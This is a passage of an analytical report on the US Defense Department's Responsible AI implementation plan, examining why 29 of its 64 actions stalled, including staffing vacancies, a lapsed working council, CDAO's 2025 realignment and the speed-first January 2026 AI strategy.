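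For the standard contract language in 3.1.1, a metric of adoption would be the share of new AI contracts that include it. A metric of results could be how often DoD used its contractual rights to test a vendor's system independently, and what it did about the faults it found. The count of completed actions would be the same whether 5% or 90% of new contracts included the language, and regardless of how DoD used those rights.

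The count also doesn't reflect how much AI the department uses. For example, if 150 of the 378 use cases had complete test plans, the share would be about 40%. If use cases then grew to 800 and those with complete test plans to 200, the share would fall to 25%. Over the same period, DoD could finish all 64 actions and report 100% completion. The figures for test plans are invented, but this could easily happen in a department that wants to adopt AI quickly.

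Counting tasks takes little effort, gives a number that people can compare from year to year, and shows which office is responsible when something is late. Measures of practice are harder to design. If operators report more AI failures this year than last, the systems may have become worse, or the operators may have become more willing to report. A rule that every system must have a test plan may produce many hasty test plans. Specialists' difficulty in defining "trust", which Jane Pinelis described in 2022, also makes practice harder to measure.

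These difficulties do not fully explain the gap, because some useful metrics would be simple. To calculate the share of use cases with a test plan, DoD would need an inventory and a yes-or-no answer for each entry, and action 1.2.4 already called for an inventory of AI activities. DoD's leaders would learn more about practice from even a rough figure, with its weaknesses stated, than from the completion rate.

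In the same performance plan, DoD also set targets for how long actual projects take to adopt data, analytics and AI in a mission, from the first idea to delivery. The time was to fall from 60.75 days in fiscal 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 44.5 in 2026. A comparable measure for Responsible AI might have been the share of those projects that finished independent testing before delivery. Without one, a manager who saved ten days by skipping tests would improve the speed figure without worsening any figure for responsibility.

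According to GAO, the January 2026 AI strategy directed the department to also use metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect its missions. These could overlap with Responsible AI, since a tool that often fails is unlikely to help a mission much. But a tool can perform well on average while its operators don't know when it is likely to fail, and its average effect on missions would not reveal that.

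An unfinished action does not prove that people are using AI irresponsibly. A service may have developed its own test procedures while it waited for the department's, or a program manager may have written good contract clauses without a template. A count of 64 tasks would not include this work, and because DoD lacks metrics of practice, it has little systematic evidence to offer in its own defense.

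It is unclear whether 1.1.3 is one of the 29. On a strict reading it should be, since the action required more than tracking the plan's progress. But CDAO may have marked it complete based on that tracking alone, in which case at least 30 actions would be unfinished by the Pathway's own wording. Either way, component leads were supposed to base their own metrics on CDAO's under 1.1.4, so they have had to either wait or create measures that may not be comparable with anyone else's.

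## Which kinds of action were lagging?

The press accounts of GAO's report do not list the 29 unfinished actions or sort them by tenet, lead office or type. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) both give only the total.

Other public documents contain useful evidence on about 16 of the 64 actions. Judging by those, DoD usually managed to produce guidance and tools, but had more trouble when it had to hire people or get several offices to act. There are exceptions, and the status of the remaining actions is unknown.

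| Public evidence | Actions |
|---|---|
| Officials reported the work done | Naming component leads (1.1.2); Responsible AI in defense planning guidance; a community of interest |
| A source reported the work unfinished | Staffing CDAO's Responsible AI office (1.1.1); adoption metrics (1.1.3); repository of use cases (1.2.2); acquisition toolkit (3.1.1); identifying the AI workforce (6.1.1); a board of advisors |
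| A product or event exists, but its official status is not public | Inventory of AI activities (1.2.4); Responsible AI in the AI strategy (1.3.1); weapons directive (1.4.2); testing framework (2.1.1); testing toolkit (2.1.2); product toolkit (3.2.1); international workshop (5.3.3) |
| Unknown | The other 48, including the Joint Staff's memorandum on requirements (4.1.1) |

DoD described work on the repository, the acquisition toolkit and the board of advisors as unfinished in its fiscal 2024 performance report, but it may have finished or dropped that work since.

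### Guidance and tools that exist

The weapons directive (1.4.2) is the clearest match between an action and a result. The policy office had to add guidance on the ethical principles to Directive 3000.09, and DoD reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, seven months after the Pathway. The new version requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway. The previous version dated from November 2012, more than seven years before DoD adopted the principles, so a revision may have been due anyway.

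The Responsible AI Toolkit (3.2.1) is also easy to find. CDAO released it in November 2023 as an online platform for assessing AI projects, and ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023) called it a key deliverable of the Pathway. CDAO drew on several existing standards, including worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD organization that brings in commercial technology. The toolkit was on time. In CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), a December 2022 interview, the office's head of Responsible AI planned to have a "minimally viable product" of its tools within a year, and CDAO released the toolkit eleven months later.

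CDAO kept working on the toolkit after that. In December 2024, it listed a version for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. CDAO reported in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*, from about the same time, that it was updating the toolkit regularly and helping to write a version for other federal agencies.

The toolkit probably also explains the "pilots" that DoD counted among its fiscal 2024 achievements. CDAO released it in the second month of that fiscal year, so the pilots were more likely trials of this toolkit than of the testing toolkit (2.1.2), which had much stricter requirements. If so, they are not good evidence that DoD marked the testing toolkit complete too early.

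Action 3.2.1 was to assemble the tools, so DoD could mark it complete even if people did not or could not use them. CDAO described the toolkit as a voluntary process, according to the DoD Inspector General's evaluation of CDAO's work on AI policy (2024). The Marine Corps told GAO, in a survey of ten components, that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny.

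The evidence on testing is more mixed. In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for testing and evaluating AI, covering the model alone, its integration into a larger system, how people work with it, and how it performs in operations. The Department of Defense's office for developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being built, published a guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), in February 2025. The guidebook treats such testing as a continuum and includes a section on CDAO's frameworks, which is some evidence that another office took them up.

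Together, the four frameworks come close to meeting action 2.1.1's requirement for a framework showing how testing fits into each stage of a system's life. The action also required guidance on turning the principles into "testable conjectures", so the frameworks alone do not prove that CDAO finished it.

The testing toolkit (2.1.2) is harder to judge. CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program publishes free software for testing AI. CDAO says the program's products address model testing, reproducibility and traceability. Such software would supply part of the toolkit, but 2.1.2 also called for test plan templates, a library of metrics, and tools that can alert operators while a fielded system is degrading or under attack. Software for testing a model before it is used would not necessarily provide those alerts. DoD has clearly done a good deal of work on 2.1.2, and it could reasonably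 have recorded the action as finished or unfinished.

Action 1.3.1 concerned Responsible AI in the department's AI strategy. In November 2023, DoD replaced its 2018 AI strategy with a new strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI. GAO says the new strategy supports Responsible AI through better data governance and stresses the need to adopt AI "responsibly and rapidly". That is probably enough to complete the action, although better data governance covers only part of what the five principles require.

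Whether work on the strategy counts as finished can depend on the auditor. GAO closed one of its older recommendations partly because CDAO had "developed and shared" implementation guidance for the strategy in March 2024. The DoD Inspector General found that the strategy's implementation plan was still a draft in June 2024, and accepted it as finished only after CDAO supplied an approved version that autumn. If the guidance and the plan were the same document, GAO gave CDAO credit for something the Inspector General still considered a draft.

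### An incomplete inventory and an uncounted forum

The inventory of AI activities (1.2.4) exists in some form. Staheli said in December 2022 that CDAO was already using one of its software tools to collect data for it. About two years later, CDAO still described its work as "building an initial list" of AI use cases. The department had listed 378 use cases by February 2026, but CDAO officials told GAO that the real number was probably higher and that they were seeking more information, according to EconoTimes.

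The inventory was also supposed to include each activity's budget line. Federal News Network reported in December 2024 that CDAO and DoD's chief information officer were developing a database to track AI spending across the department. So DoD apparently did not have that information in one place two and a half years after the Pathway. The inventory looks unfinished, since the people who keep it consider it too short and it may still lack budget data. But DoD could have marked the action complete once components began reporting.

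The workshop on AI ethics, safety and trust (5.3.3) may have taken place. According to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024), the office held a forum on Responsible AI in defense in Reston, Virginia, on 28–30 October 2024. It included the first in-person meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of allied and partner countries. If academics and companies also took part, the forum would have met the description of the workshop.

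But DoD's total of complete actions had reached 35 by four weeks before the forum, and it was no higher in April 2026. If the forum had completed 5.3.3, the total should have risen. DoD may have already marked the workshop complete because of an earlier event, or may not have counted the forum. Officials may also have counted the forum and reopened a different action.

### Counting the AI workforce

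The most complete evidence of delay is for 6.1.1, the action to identify and track AI expertise using standard codes in personnel records. It comes from a December 2023 GAO report requested by the House Armed Services Committee. GAO examined the department's AI workforce as a whole, not the Pathway, but much of the work it reviewed is what 6.1.1 called for.

GAO found that DoD could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. As a result, DoD could not assess its current AI workforce or forecast the one it would need.

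DoD normally solves this problem by writing a standard definition of a workforce, then attaching codes to the relevant people or positions in its data systems. For civilians, it mostly uses occupational codes, such as 1560 for data science, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. Each military service has its own codes for uniformed personnel.

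AI work does not fit neatly into this system because people in many occupations do it. CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, surveyed civilians who said they did AI work, and 93 responded. Just over a quarter were operations researchers, and the rest included computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it shows why DoD cannot just count everyone with one job title. In interviews in 2021, 11 of 16 DoD organizations gave the lack of a definition as a reason they had not begun their own AI workforce strategies.

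DoD made a good start in September 2022, when it approved five AI "work roles" and added them to its cyber workforce framework after holding focus groups with experts from 14 organizations. A work role is a set of tasks with the knowledge and skills they require, and each role has a three-digit code. For example, an AI and machine learning specialist designs, develops and modifies AI applications.

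Five steps remained, according to CDAO:

- load the codes into the workforce data systems
- decide which tasks and skills are essential to each role
- make CDAO a voting member of the board that approves changes to the roles
- update two policy documents on the cyber workforce
- set the education, training and other qualifications for each role

The data systems could already accept the codes, according to DoD's documents. Someone still had to decide which positions involved AI work and enter a code for each. CDAO named itself, the personnel office, the military services and other DoD organizations as potentially responsible for this step.

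CDAO had told these offices that they might have work to do, but had not assigned it or set a timeline. GAO thought CDAO had the authority to do both. CDAO officials said they did not want to finish defining the workforce until OPM had finished its own work on AI jobs. A law had required OPM to create or update an occupational series for AI by June 2022. OPM decided that a new series would not suit agencies' varied needs, and planned to issue guidance on classifying AI jobs instead.

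GAO did not accept this as a reason to wait. OPM expected to finish the guidance in 2023, while DoD estimated that updating its workforce policies could take until January 2025. DoD could therefore start its own work and adjust it when the guidance arrived. OPM also missed its date. That makes GAO's forecast look optimistic, but it strengthens the case for not waiting.

Some organizations had found partial solutions in the meantime. The Air Force created six special identifiers for enlisted personnel with AI experience or training. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency added AI skills to its personnel records so managers could find people by keyword. These methods help managers staff projects, but they do not produce a department-wide count.

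GAO recommended that CDAO assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set a timeline for them. It also recommended that the personnel office make its workforce plan consistent with the department's other plans. The workforce plan used terms such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", while the other plans referred to "critical technology areas".

DoD partially agreed with all three recommendations. According to DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*, DoD wanted the first two to name the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness as a coordinating office. GAO declined because CDAO could already coordinate with the Under Secretary. DoD also argued that GAO had confused work roles with occupational series, but GAO replied that DoD had not explained how.

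The dispute over the coordinating office shows that naming a lead office in the plan did not settle who would do the work. The Pathway had already made the personnel office and several others responsible for 6.1.1, but eighteen months later DoD and GAO were still discussing which offices should be named, and nobody had assigned the remaining steps.

In August 2024 DoD sent GAO a plan for acting on the recommendations. DoD promised to code the work roles by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out that recommendation fully. It also promised to finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, through new guidance on AI officers in the components and managers for the AI workforce. This order is odd, because DoD would finish coding the workforce six months before it settled who was responsible for identifying it.

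As of September 2025, DoD had given GAO no further information. GAO listed the first two recommendations as open and the third as partially addressed, because DoD had brought its workforce plan closer to its other plans but still used inconsistent terms. GAO still considered its workforce recommendations open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The September 2026 date has passed with no public sign that DoD met it. If DoD meets the March 2027 date, it will have taken almost five years from the signing of the Pathway.

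Action 6.1.1, which asked for a way to identify and track AI expertise, is therefore probably one of the 29. But an official could have marked it complete in September 2022, when the five roles received their codes, even though DoD could not count its AI workforce.

### Weaker signs of delay

Staffing CDAO's Responsible AI office (1.1.1) is very likely unfinished. The action was to "fully staff" the office, and Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that only three of its ten authorized positions were filled in February 2026. The adoption metrics (1.1.3) are probably unfinished too, since GAO reportedly found that CDAO had none beyond its count of completed actions. CDAO had understood the need for such metrics early. In December 2022, Staheli wanted to know whether the work was "having an impact", as well as which tasks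 were complete.

Staheli also said CDAO was already working on the acquisition actions with the team behind Tradewind, a DoD program for buying AI. Almost two years later, the acquisition toolkit (3.1.1) was still unfinished.

The evidence on the Joint Staff's memorandum (4.1.1) is weaker. Bot Mutiny reports that Joint Staff officials told GAO they had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway while the Working Council was not meeting. They could easily have meant the memorandum, which the Joint Staff led and which concerned how the whole department sets requirements, but they may have meant other actions in which the Joint Staff took part. Even if they meant the memorandum, it may have been finished despite the trouble.

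In GAO's survey, four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their chosen AI use case matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes. That could happen if the Joint Staff never wrote the memorandum, but also if it did and those systems' requirements were older, so 4.1.1 stays in the "unknown" group.

### Did DoD finish the documents first?

A plausible explanation is that DoD finished the documents but not the work that needed staff, money or several offices. Action 6.1.1 fits this explanation well. Experts wrote the five work roles and a board approved them within months of the Pathway, but DoD gave itself until September 2026 to put the codes for those roles into personnel records. The weapons directive, the testing frameworks and the 2023 strategy also fit, as do the vacancies in CDAO's office.

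But DoD was late with documents too. In February 2022 the Deputy Secretary ordered CDAO and the department's administration office to produce a charter for CDAO by 1 June. The DoD Inspector General found it still in draft two years after that deadline. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across DoD and a shortage of staff in the administration office to publish policy. DoD issued the charter within days of the Inspector General's report in November 2024, but the accompanying instruction was still a draft in December, according to Federal News Network.

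The charter came from a separate order, so its delay does not account for any of the 29 unfinished actions, but it does show that a document can need staff and cooperation just as a training program does. Within the Pathway, the acquisition toolkit was late even though its main part is standard contract language. CDAO could also have drafted a first set of metrics for 1.1.3 largely by itself, though it would have needed data from the Department's components.

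Naming component leads (1.1.2) was one exception in the other direction. It required every component to act, though the step was easy, and CDAO officials counted it among the first actions completed.

A better explanation may be how much an office had to settle with others before it could finish. The weapons directive and CDAO's charter were both department-wide directives, but DoD reissued the weapons directive seven months after the Pathway and took nearly three years to produce the charter. The policy office was already responsible for the weapons directive and only had to revise it. The charter had to define CDAO's role alongside existing offices, including the chief information officer's, which disagreed with CDAO about what "digital infrastructure" meant. This explanation also fits the toolkit, which CDAO could build and release itself, and the workforce codes, which it could not enter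 alone, but it fits the missing metrics less well.

At the end of fiscal 2024, both CDAO and other offices had unfinished actions, but nobody has published how many of the 29 belonged to each. CDAO said in a performance report that its Responsible AI Division and its partners had completed every action they led. If this had covered all 30 actions that CDAO leads, other offices would have completed only 5 of their 34, and all 29 unfinished actions would have been theirs. But CDAO also leads the repository of use cases and the acquisition toolkit, and the same report showed that neither was finished.

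All these comparisons rely on a skewed sample. An outsider can find a toolkit on a website but can't see whether a component sent CDAO its yearly report. Auditors tend to write about problems, and GAO has focused particularly on staffing. Finished products and unfilled jobs would therefore stand out even if DoD had completed documents and other work at the same rate.

The sample is too small to compare the tenets. Of the 16 actions with useful evidence, at least seven are about governance. The 16 include only one of the 13 workforce actions and none of the four requirements actions. Even if all six actions that a source reported as unfinished are still open, they make up only about a fifth of the 29 unfinished actions.

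## What reasons did officials give?

Press accounts of GAO's report give no official explanation for the 29 unfinished actions as a group. CDAO officials did tell GAO why the Working Council had stopped meeting and why most of the Responsible AI Division's positions were vacant.

Officials have explained a few delays individually. They told GAO in the earlier workforce review that identifying AI staff (6.1.1) had to wait for OPM and needed more money. They also attributed the review of CDAO's planned board of advisors to changes in the office's leadership and requirements.

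GAO linked the council and the vacancies to Responsible AI work in general. It concluded that CDAO had supported this work since 2022 but faced "collaboration and workforce challenges". Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes both give the count of 29 right after mentioning the vacancies, so GAO may have presented them together. That would suggest a connection, but it would not mean GAO found that the vacancies caused the delays. Any closer link to particular actions is mostly an inference.

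### Why the Working Council stopped meeting

CDAO officials told GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because they had other priorities. These included a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks, according to EconoTimes.

CDAO described work of both kinds in its late-2024 compliance statement. It had already published guidelines to help components deal with the risks of generative AI when they buy, build or deploy it, and the toolkit was to give them further help. The Pathway was finished five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could hardly have planned for this work.

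The government-wide effort was almost certainly the one that followed a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The memorandum required agencies to identify AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety and apply minimum risk-management practices to them. CDAO was writing guidance on how DoD's components should comply. It also co-chaired a White House working group that was adapting DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit for other federal agencies.

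The work that displaced the council was itself Responsible AI work. A small team that can't do both has some reason to write guidance that people across the department need rather than organize a meeting. But it is odd that CDAO was helping civilian agencies use DoD's toolkit while DoD's own components had no working-level forum to discuss it.

The explanation accounts better for why the council stopped meeting than for why it went so long without a meeting. CDAO had listed a generative AI version of its toolkit by December 2024, and it planned to check its approach to the White House memorandum by 10 January 2025. The council did not meet for about another seven months. Officials may have kept working on both projects, but an occasional meeting of colonels and civilian managers should take little time.

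CDAO also brought people together for other purposes. In the spring of 2024, it held two meetings of a working group on the 2023 AI adoption strategy, with representatives of 44 DoD organizations, according to the DoD Inspector General. That October, CDAO ran its three-day forum on Responsible AI.

CDAO's senior governing council was still meeting regularly in late 2024. The Working Council was supposed to report problems to it, so when the Working Council lapsed, the senior officials lost one of their sources of information about the plan. CDAO probably let the Working Council lapse because its meetings were the easiest to drop.

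### What the lapse cost the components

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had Responsible AI problems that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny describes complaints from the Air Force and the Joint Staff.

Air Force officials were building their own structure for governing AI and had difficulty learning about other components' practices. For example, if the Navy had already worked out who should sit on an AI review board, the Air Force may have had to ask around or solve the problem again. The Pathway included a written alternative, the central repository of exemplary use cases (1.2.2), but it was also late.

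The Joint Staff's complaint is more relevant to the 29 actions. Its officials said they had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway, but they did not name an action they had failed to finish. This is the closest any official came to blaming the lapse for delays in the plan itself.

Neither complaint shows that work stopped. Components could still contact each other directly, and the Air Force was setting up its governance structure during the lapse. The lapse probably hurt actions that required several organizations to agree more than those that one office could finish alone.

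### The missing charter

The council resumed meeting in August 2025 but still had no charter setting out its members' roles and responsibilities or how often they should meet. The 2022 Pathway had required the council to adopt one, which gave it more than two years before the meetings stopped and more than four before GAO published its report. GAO warned that the council could lapse again and recommended that CDAO issue a charter.

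The lack of a charter helps explain why the lapse lasted so long, but not why it began. If a charter had required quarterly meetings, members could have pointed to a missed one and asked CDAO for a new date. But a charter would not have given CDAO more staff, and officials with the same competing work might have canceled the meetings anyway.

The council also restarted while GAO was auditing DoD's work on Responsible AI. GAO surveyed components from 12 June to 14 August 2025. GAO's questions may have prompted CDAO to call a meeting, although no official is reported to have said so.

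### Seven vacancies out of ten

In a 2023 memorandum on resources, DoD authorized ten positions for the Responsible AI Division. They included posts for specialists in systems engineering, program management and AI ethics, according to Bureaucracy Times. Oliverio also reported that the division had filled only three of them by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others or increase staffing while the office restructured.

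GAO did not identify which seven positions were vacant. Without a program manager, the division might have nobody to press other offices about late actions. If it lacked systems engineers, it would have trouble advising components on tests. Either way, three people were supporting a department with at least 378 AI use cases, or 126 per person, though the division does not have to review every use case.

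The action on staffing the office (1.1.1) is unfinished because positions are vacant, so the reason officials gave for not hiring is, in effect, also a reason for its delay.

The press accounts give the vacancy figure only for February 2026, so it is unclear how much the vacancies explain why progress on the other actions stopped after September 2024. If DoD had filled most of the positions in 2023 and people then left, the departures could explain the standstill. If DoD never filled most of them, the vacancies explain less, because the division was just as short of people when DoD was completing its first 35 actions.

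CDAO said that the division and its partners had completed all their own actions by the end of fiscal 2024, which also weakens the staffing explanation. If that is true, the vacancies could slow the remaining actions only indirectly, for example by leaving fewer people to help other offices.

Restructuring could plausibly explain why CDAO was not hiring in early 2026. Managers may not have known which branch would need a new employee, or whether a position would be kept. CDAO may also intend to move some of the division's work to two other branches that, according to GAO, plan to work on Responsible AI. But the restructuring followed DoD's realignment of CDAO in August 2025, about two years after DoD authorized the positions, so it can't explain any earlier vacancies.

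### CDAO's move down the hierarchy

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called this "an effective demotion". Feinberg's stated aims included delivering AI capabilities faster, connecting research more closely with operational use, and settling who would look after and pay for major AI platforms. None of the aims quoted in that paper mentions Responsible AI.

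The move reversed a decision by Feinberg's predecessor, Kathleen Hicks, who ordered in December 2021 that the new CDAO report directly to the Deputy Secretary. CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had started in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. Hicks later said the aim was an "empowered" office. DoD issued the Pathway six months after Hicks's order, when CDAO reported directly to the official who signed the plan.

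Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that moving such an office down signals to the armed forces that the office is not a priority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) called the move a demotion and warned that it could put the president's plans for AI dominance at risk.

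Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it had given the office an opportunity to "move much more quickly". He was talking about delivering AI across the department, and the critics were also mainly concerned with adoption.

The move could help or hurt the 64 actions. CDAO leads 30 of them and the research and engineering office leads five, so one Under Secretary now oversees the lead offices for more than half of the plan and can settle disagreements between the two. But the acquisition, policy and personnel offices have their own under secretaries. When one of those offices was late, CDAO could once take the problem straight to the Deputy Secretary. It now has to go through its own Under Secretary, who is roughly the equal of theirs.

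The second concern has a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit also once reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Senior defense officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress then ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense.

### Departures and the hiring freeze

CDAO was reorganized in 2025, the same year DoD made large cuts to its civilian staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth froze civilian hiring on 28 February, so vacant positions could be filled only with his approval. DoD eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions that year, about 10% of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

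Many of those who left used a program that let employees resign and keep their pay until the end of September. MeriTalk reported that DoD approved about 53,200 applications and that, because of the freeze, it hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years. DoD still hired some 30,000 people for jobs exempt from the freeze, according to Defense One (2026). GAO found that DoD had not assessed how the cuts affected readiness or workload.

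These figures cover the whole department, so they do not show how many people left CDAO. An office that started with ten people and lost the average share would still have had nine. The Responsible AI Division had three, which suggests that the general cuts were not the only cause, though a small office can lose most of its staff through a few resignations. The freeze may also have stopped the division from replacing people, at least in civilian positions. But officials reportedly told GAO that the restructuring was why they did not expect to hire.

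CDAO's leadership changed too. Craig Martell, who led the office when it issued guidance on the 2023 strategy, had left the post by September 2024. The official who replied to the Inspector General that month was an acting deputy, and Mapes was also in an acting role in May 2026. Acting officials may find it harder to get other parts of the department to commit to work that will take years.

### CDAO's unclear role

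In November 2024, the DoD Inspector General reported an older problem, that DoD had not clearly defined CDAO's roles and responsibilities for the rest of the department. The evaluation ran from January 2023 to June 2024.

DoD created CDAO by merging four organizations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. More than two years later, the Inspector General found over 60 official documents, including directives and strategic guidance, whose assigned owner was still one of the four. CDAO's draft charter and the accompanying draft instruction would have canceled or absorbed only six of them. An official checking who was responsible for an AI policy could therefore find the name of an office that no longer existed.

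Officials from CDAO and the chief information officer's office agreed that the lack of policy had caused confusion. They had begun to sort out the overlap, and in March 2024 CDAO took over two data-sharing policies. An official in the administration office, which was helping to write CDAO's charter, told the Inspector General that the charter would help everyone "understand the rules of the road".

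GAO had already warned DoD about this problem in March 2022, when it found that the department had no guidance clearly defining its components' roles in AI. Three months later, DoD issued the Pathway, which gave 64 actions to offices across the department.

CDAO disputed part of the Inspector General's argument. Its acting deputy chief for policy acknowledged that DoD might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but denied that the lack of a traditional implementation plan for the 2023 strategy was a reason. CDAO wanted the report to cite the department's "organizationally siloed structure", which it said might be preventing components from adopting AI uniformly. The Inspector General declined because it had no evidence that the structure was having this effect.

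CDAO had an interest in citing silos, since that moved the blame to the department as a whole. But silos would also help explain delays in the Pathway, where more than half of the actions depend on other lead offices. The Joint Staff's complaint and the slow work on personnel codes are both consistent with this explanation.

The Inspector General did not examine the 64 actions, so any link between its findings and those actions is an inference. The Pathway named a lead office for each action, which should have made unclear roles less of a problem there than elsewhere. Unclear roles would matter most when the lead office needed something from others, such as the cloud services and data access for a shared test range (2.1.3).

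Some evidence also suggests that unclear roles were not the main cause. DoD completed 35 actions while CDAO had no charter. It issued the charter in November 2024 and, by its own records, made no net progress over the next 17 months. A clearer role for CDAO was evidently not enough to advance the plan, though the Working Council stopped meeting at about the same time, which may have offset any benefit.

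### Do the dates fit?

| Date | Event | Actions complete |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Deputy Secretary Hicks signs the Pathway | — |
| 2023 | DoD authorizes ten Responsible AI positions | — |
| 30 September 2024 | Fiscal 2024 ends | 35 |
| Late 2024 | The Working Council stops meeting, and DoD issues CDAO's charter | — |
| February 2025 | Hegseth freezes civilian hiring | — |
| August 2025 | The council resumes, and DoD moves CDAO | — |
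| February 2026 | Three of the ten positions are filled | — |
| April 2026 | CDAO's records show no net gain | 35 |

The Working Council stopped meeting more than two years after the Pathway. Its lapse, the hiring freeze and CDAO's move all happened in the 18 months after September 2024, so they cannot explain why 29 actions were still incomplete that month. At that point, however, DoD was only one action behind its own schedule. Measured against that schedule, the gap to explain is DoD's lack of net progress over the next 18 months, and the three events might help explain that.

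The lapse alone is still not a good explanation for the standstill. If it had been the main obstacle, DoD should have started completing actions again once the council resumed, but eight months later the total had not changed. The restructuring may have become the new obstacle, or the council may have needed longer to restart the work. However, there were so many disruptions in 18 months that almost any delay could be blamed on one of them.

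The vacancies at CDAO cannot directly explain delays in the 34 actions that other offices lead. If all 29 unfinished actions were CDAO's, it would have finished only one of its 30 while the other offices finished all of theirs. That is very unlikely, because CDAO had released its Responsible AI Toolkit and four testing frameworks by mid-2024, and the work on personnel codes involves several other offices.

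CDAO's staff shortage could still delay other offices, because some have to wait for its metrics, curricula or contract language and others may need its advice. But under the Pathway, components also had to find their own people and money. A component that never assigned anyone to an action would not have finished it even if CDAO had filled all ten positions, and the 2025 cuts probably made it harder for components to spare staff.

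Most of the reported reasons come from CDAO officials, who were not in a good position to explain such cases. Apart from the complaints about the council, press accounts of GAO's report include no explanation from the other lead offices for their unfinished actions. The simplest way to learn more would be to ask each lead office why its actions were late.

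## Does the 2022 plan still govern how DoD uses AI?

The 2022 plan still formally governs how DoD uses AI. DoD does not appear to have rescinded or amended the Pathway, and GAO still treats it as the source of the department's Responsible AI roles. But in 2026 the Defense Secretary and the President both issued newer AI orders that put speed first, and these outrank the Pathway, which a Deputy Secretary signed.

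### What the January 2026 strategy ordered

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued DoD's current AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It was one of three coordinated memoranda, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the six-page strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" warfighting force across all its components. Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

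The strategy is built around seven "pace-setting projects". One is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from planning a campaign to executing strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives DoD's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single leader, reports monthly to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and had six months to hold its first demonstration. The military departments, combatant commands and defense agencies each had 30 days to name at least three projects of their own to follow soon after.

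Hegseth also wanted new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. An office that refuses CDAO's request for data now has seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth named testing and certification among the areas where DoD must remove "blockers".

CDAO has to measure how quickly the seven projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. DoD will base future funding mainly on use and mission effects. This gives the new metrics far more weight than the adoption metrics in action 1.1.3, which were not tied to funding and which CDAO reportedly never developed. It also gives program managers a stronger reason to get a tool into wide use than to find out how it fails.

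### A different meaning for "Responsible AI"

Near the end of the strategy, Hegseth "clarified" what Responsible AI means, under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism" in favor of "hard-nosed realism". He said the models DoD uses must not have ideological "tuning" that stops them from giving objectively truthful answers, and must be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a vendor's list of things customers may not do with its product.

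CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models. The acquisition office had 180 days, until 8 July, to start putting "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

In 2026, the department designated Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk because of a dispute over usage limits. Anthropic asked a federal appeals court on 13 October to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to Bot Mutiny.

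In the Pathway, Responsible AI meant applying the five ethical principles to all of DoD's work on AI. Hegseth's version is much narrower and mostly concerns what a vendor's model outputs and which uses it allows. Defense One (2026) noted that his strategy does not mention ethical use. The strategy also does not mention the five principles or the Pathway.

The two meanings are compatible, at least in theory. Vendors set usage policies to limit what DoD does with their models, and DoD sets limits on itself through the five principles. DoD could buy a model with no vendor limits and still test it, train its operators and watch how it performs. Removing the vendor's limits makes DoD's own safeguards more important, because they and the law are then the main restraints left.

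They come closest to conflict over bias. Suppose a model that identifies people in video makes more mistakes with some skin tones, and engineers retrain it to correct this. The retraining would satisfy DoD's principle of minimizing unintended bias, and it should also satisfy Hegseth because it makes the model more accurate. But a vendor afraid of losing its contract may avoid any adjustment that a buyer could mistake for ideological tuning.

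Objectivity is also hard to measure outside simple factual questions. A benchmark can show whether a model counts the tanks in an image correctly. A commentator quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first. Human analysts disagree about these questions, so whoever writes the benchmark has to treat somebody's judgment as the right answer.

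### Was the Pathway rescinded?

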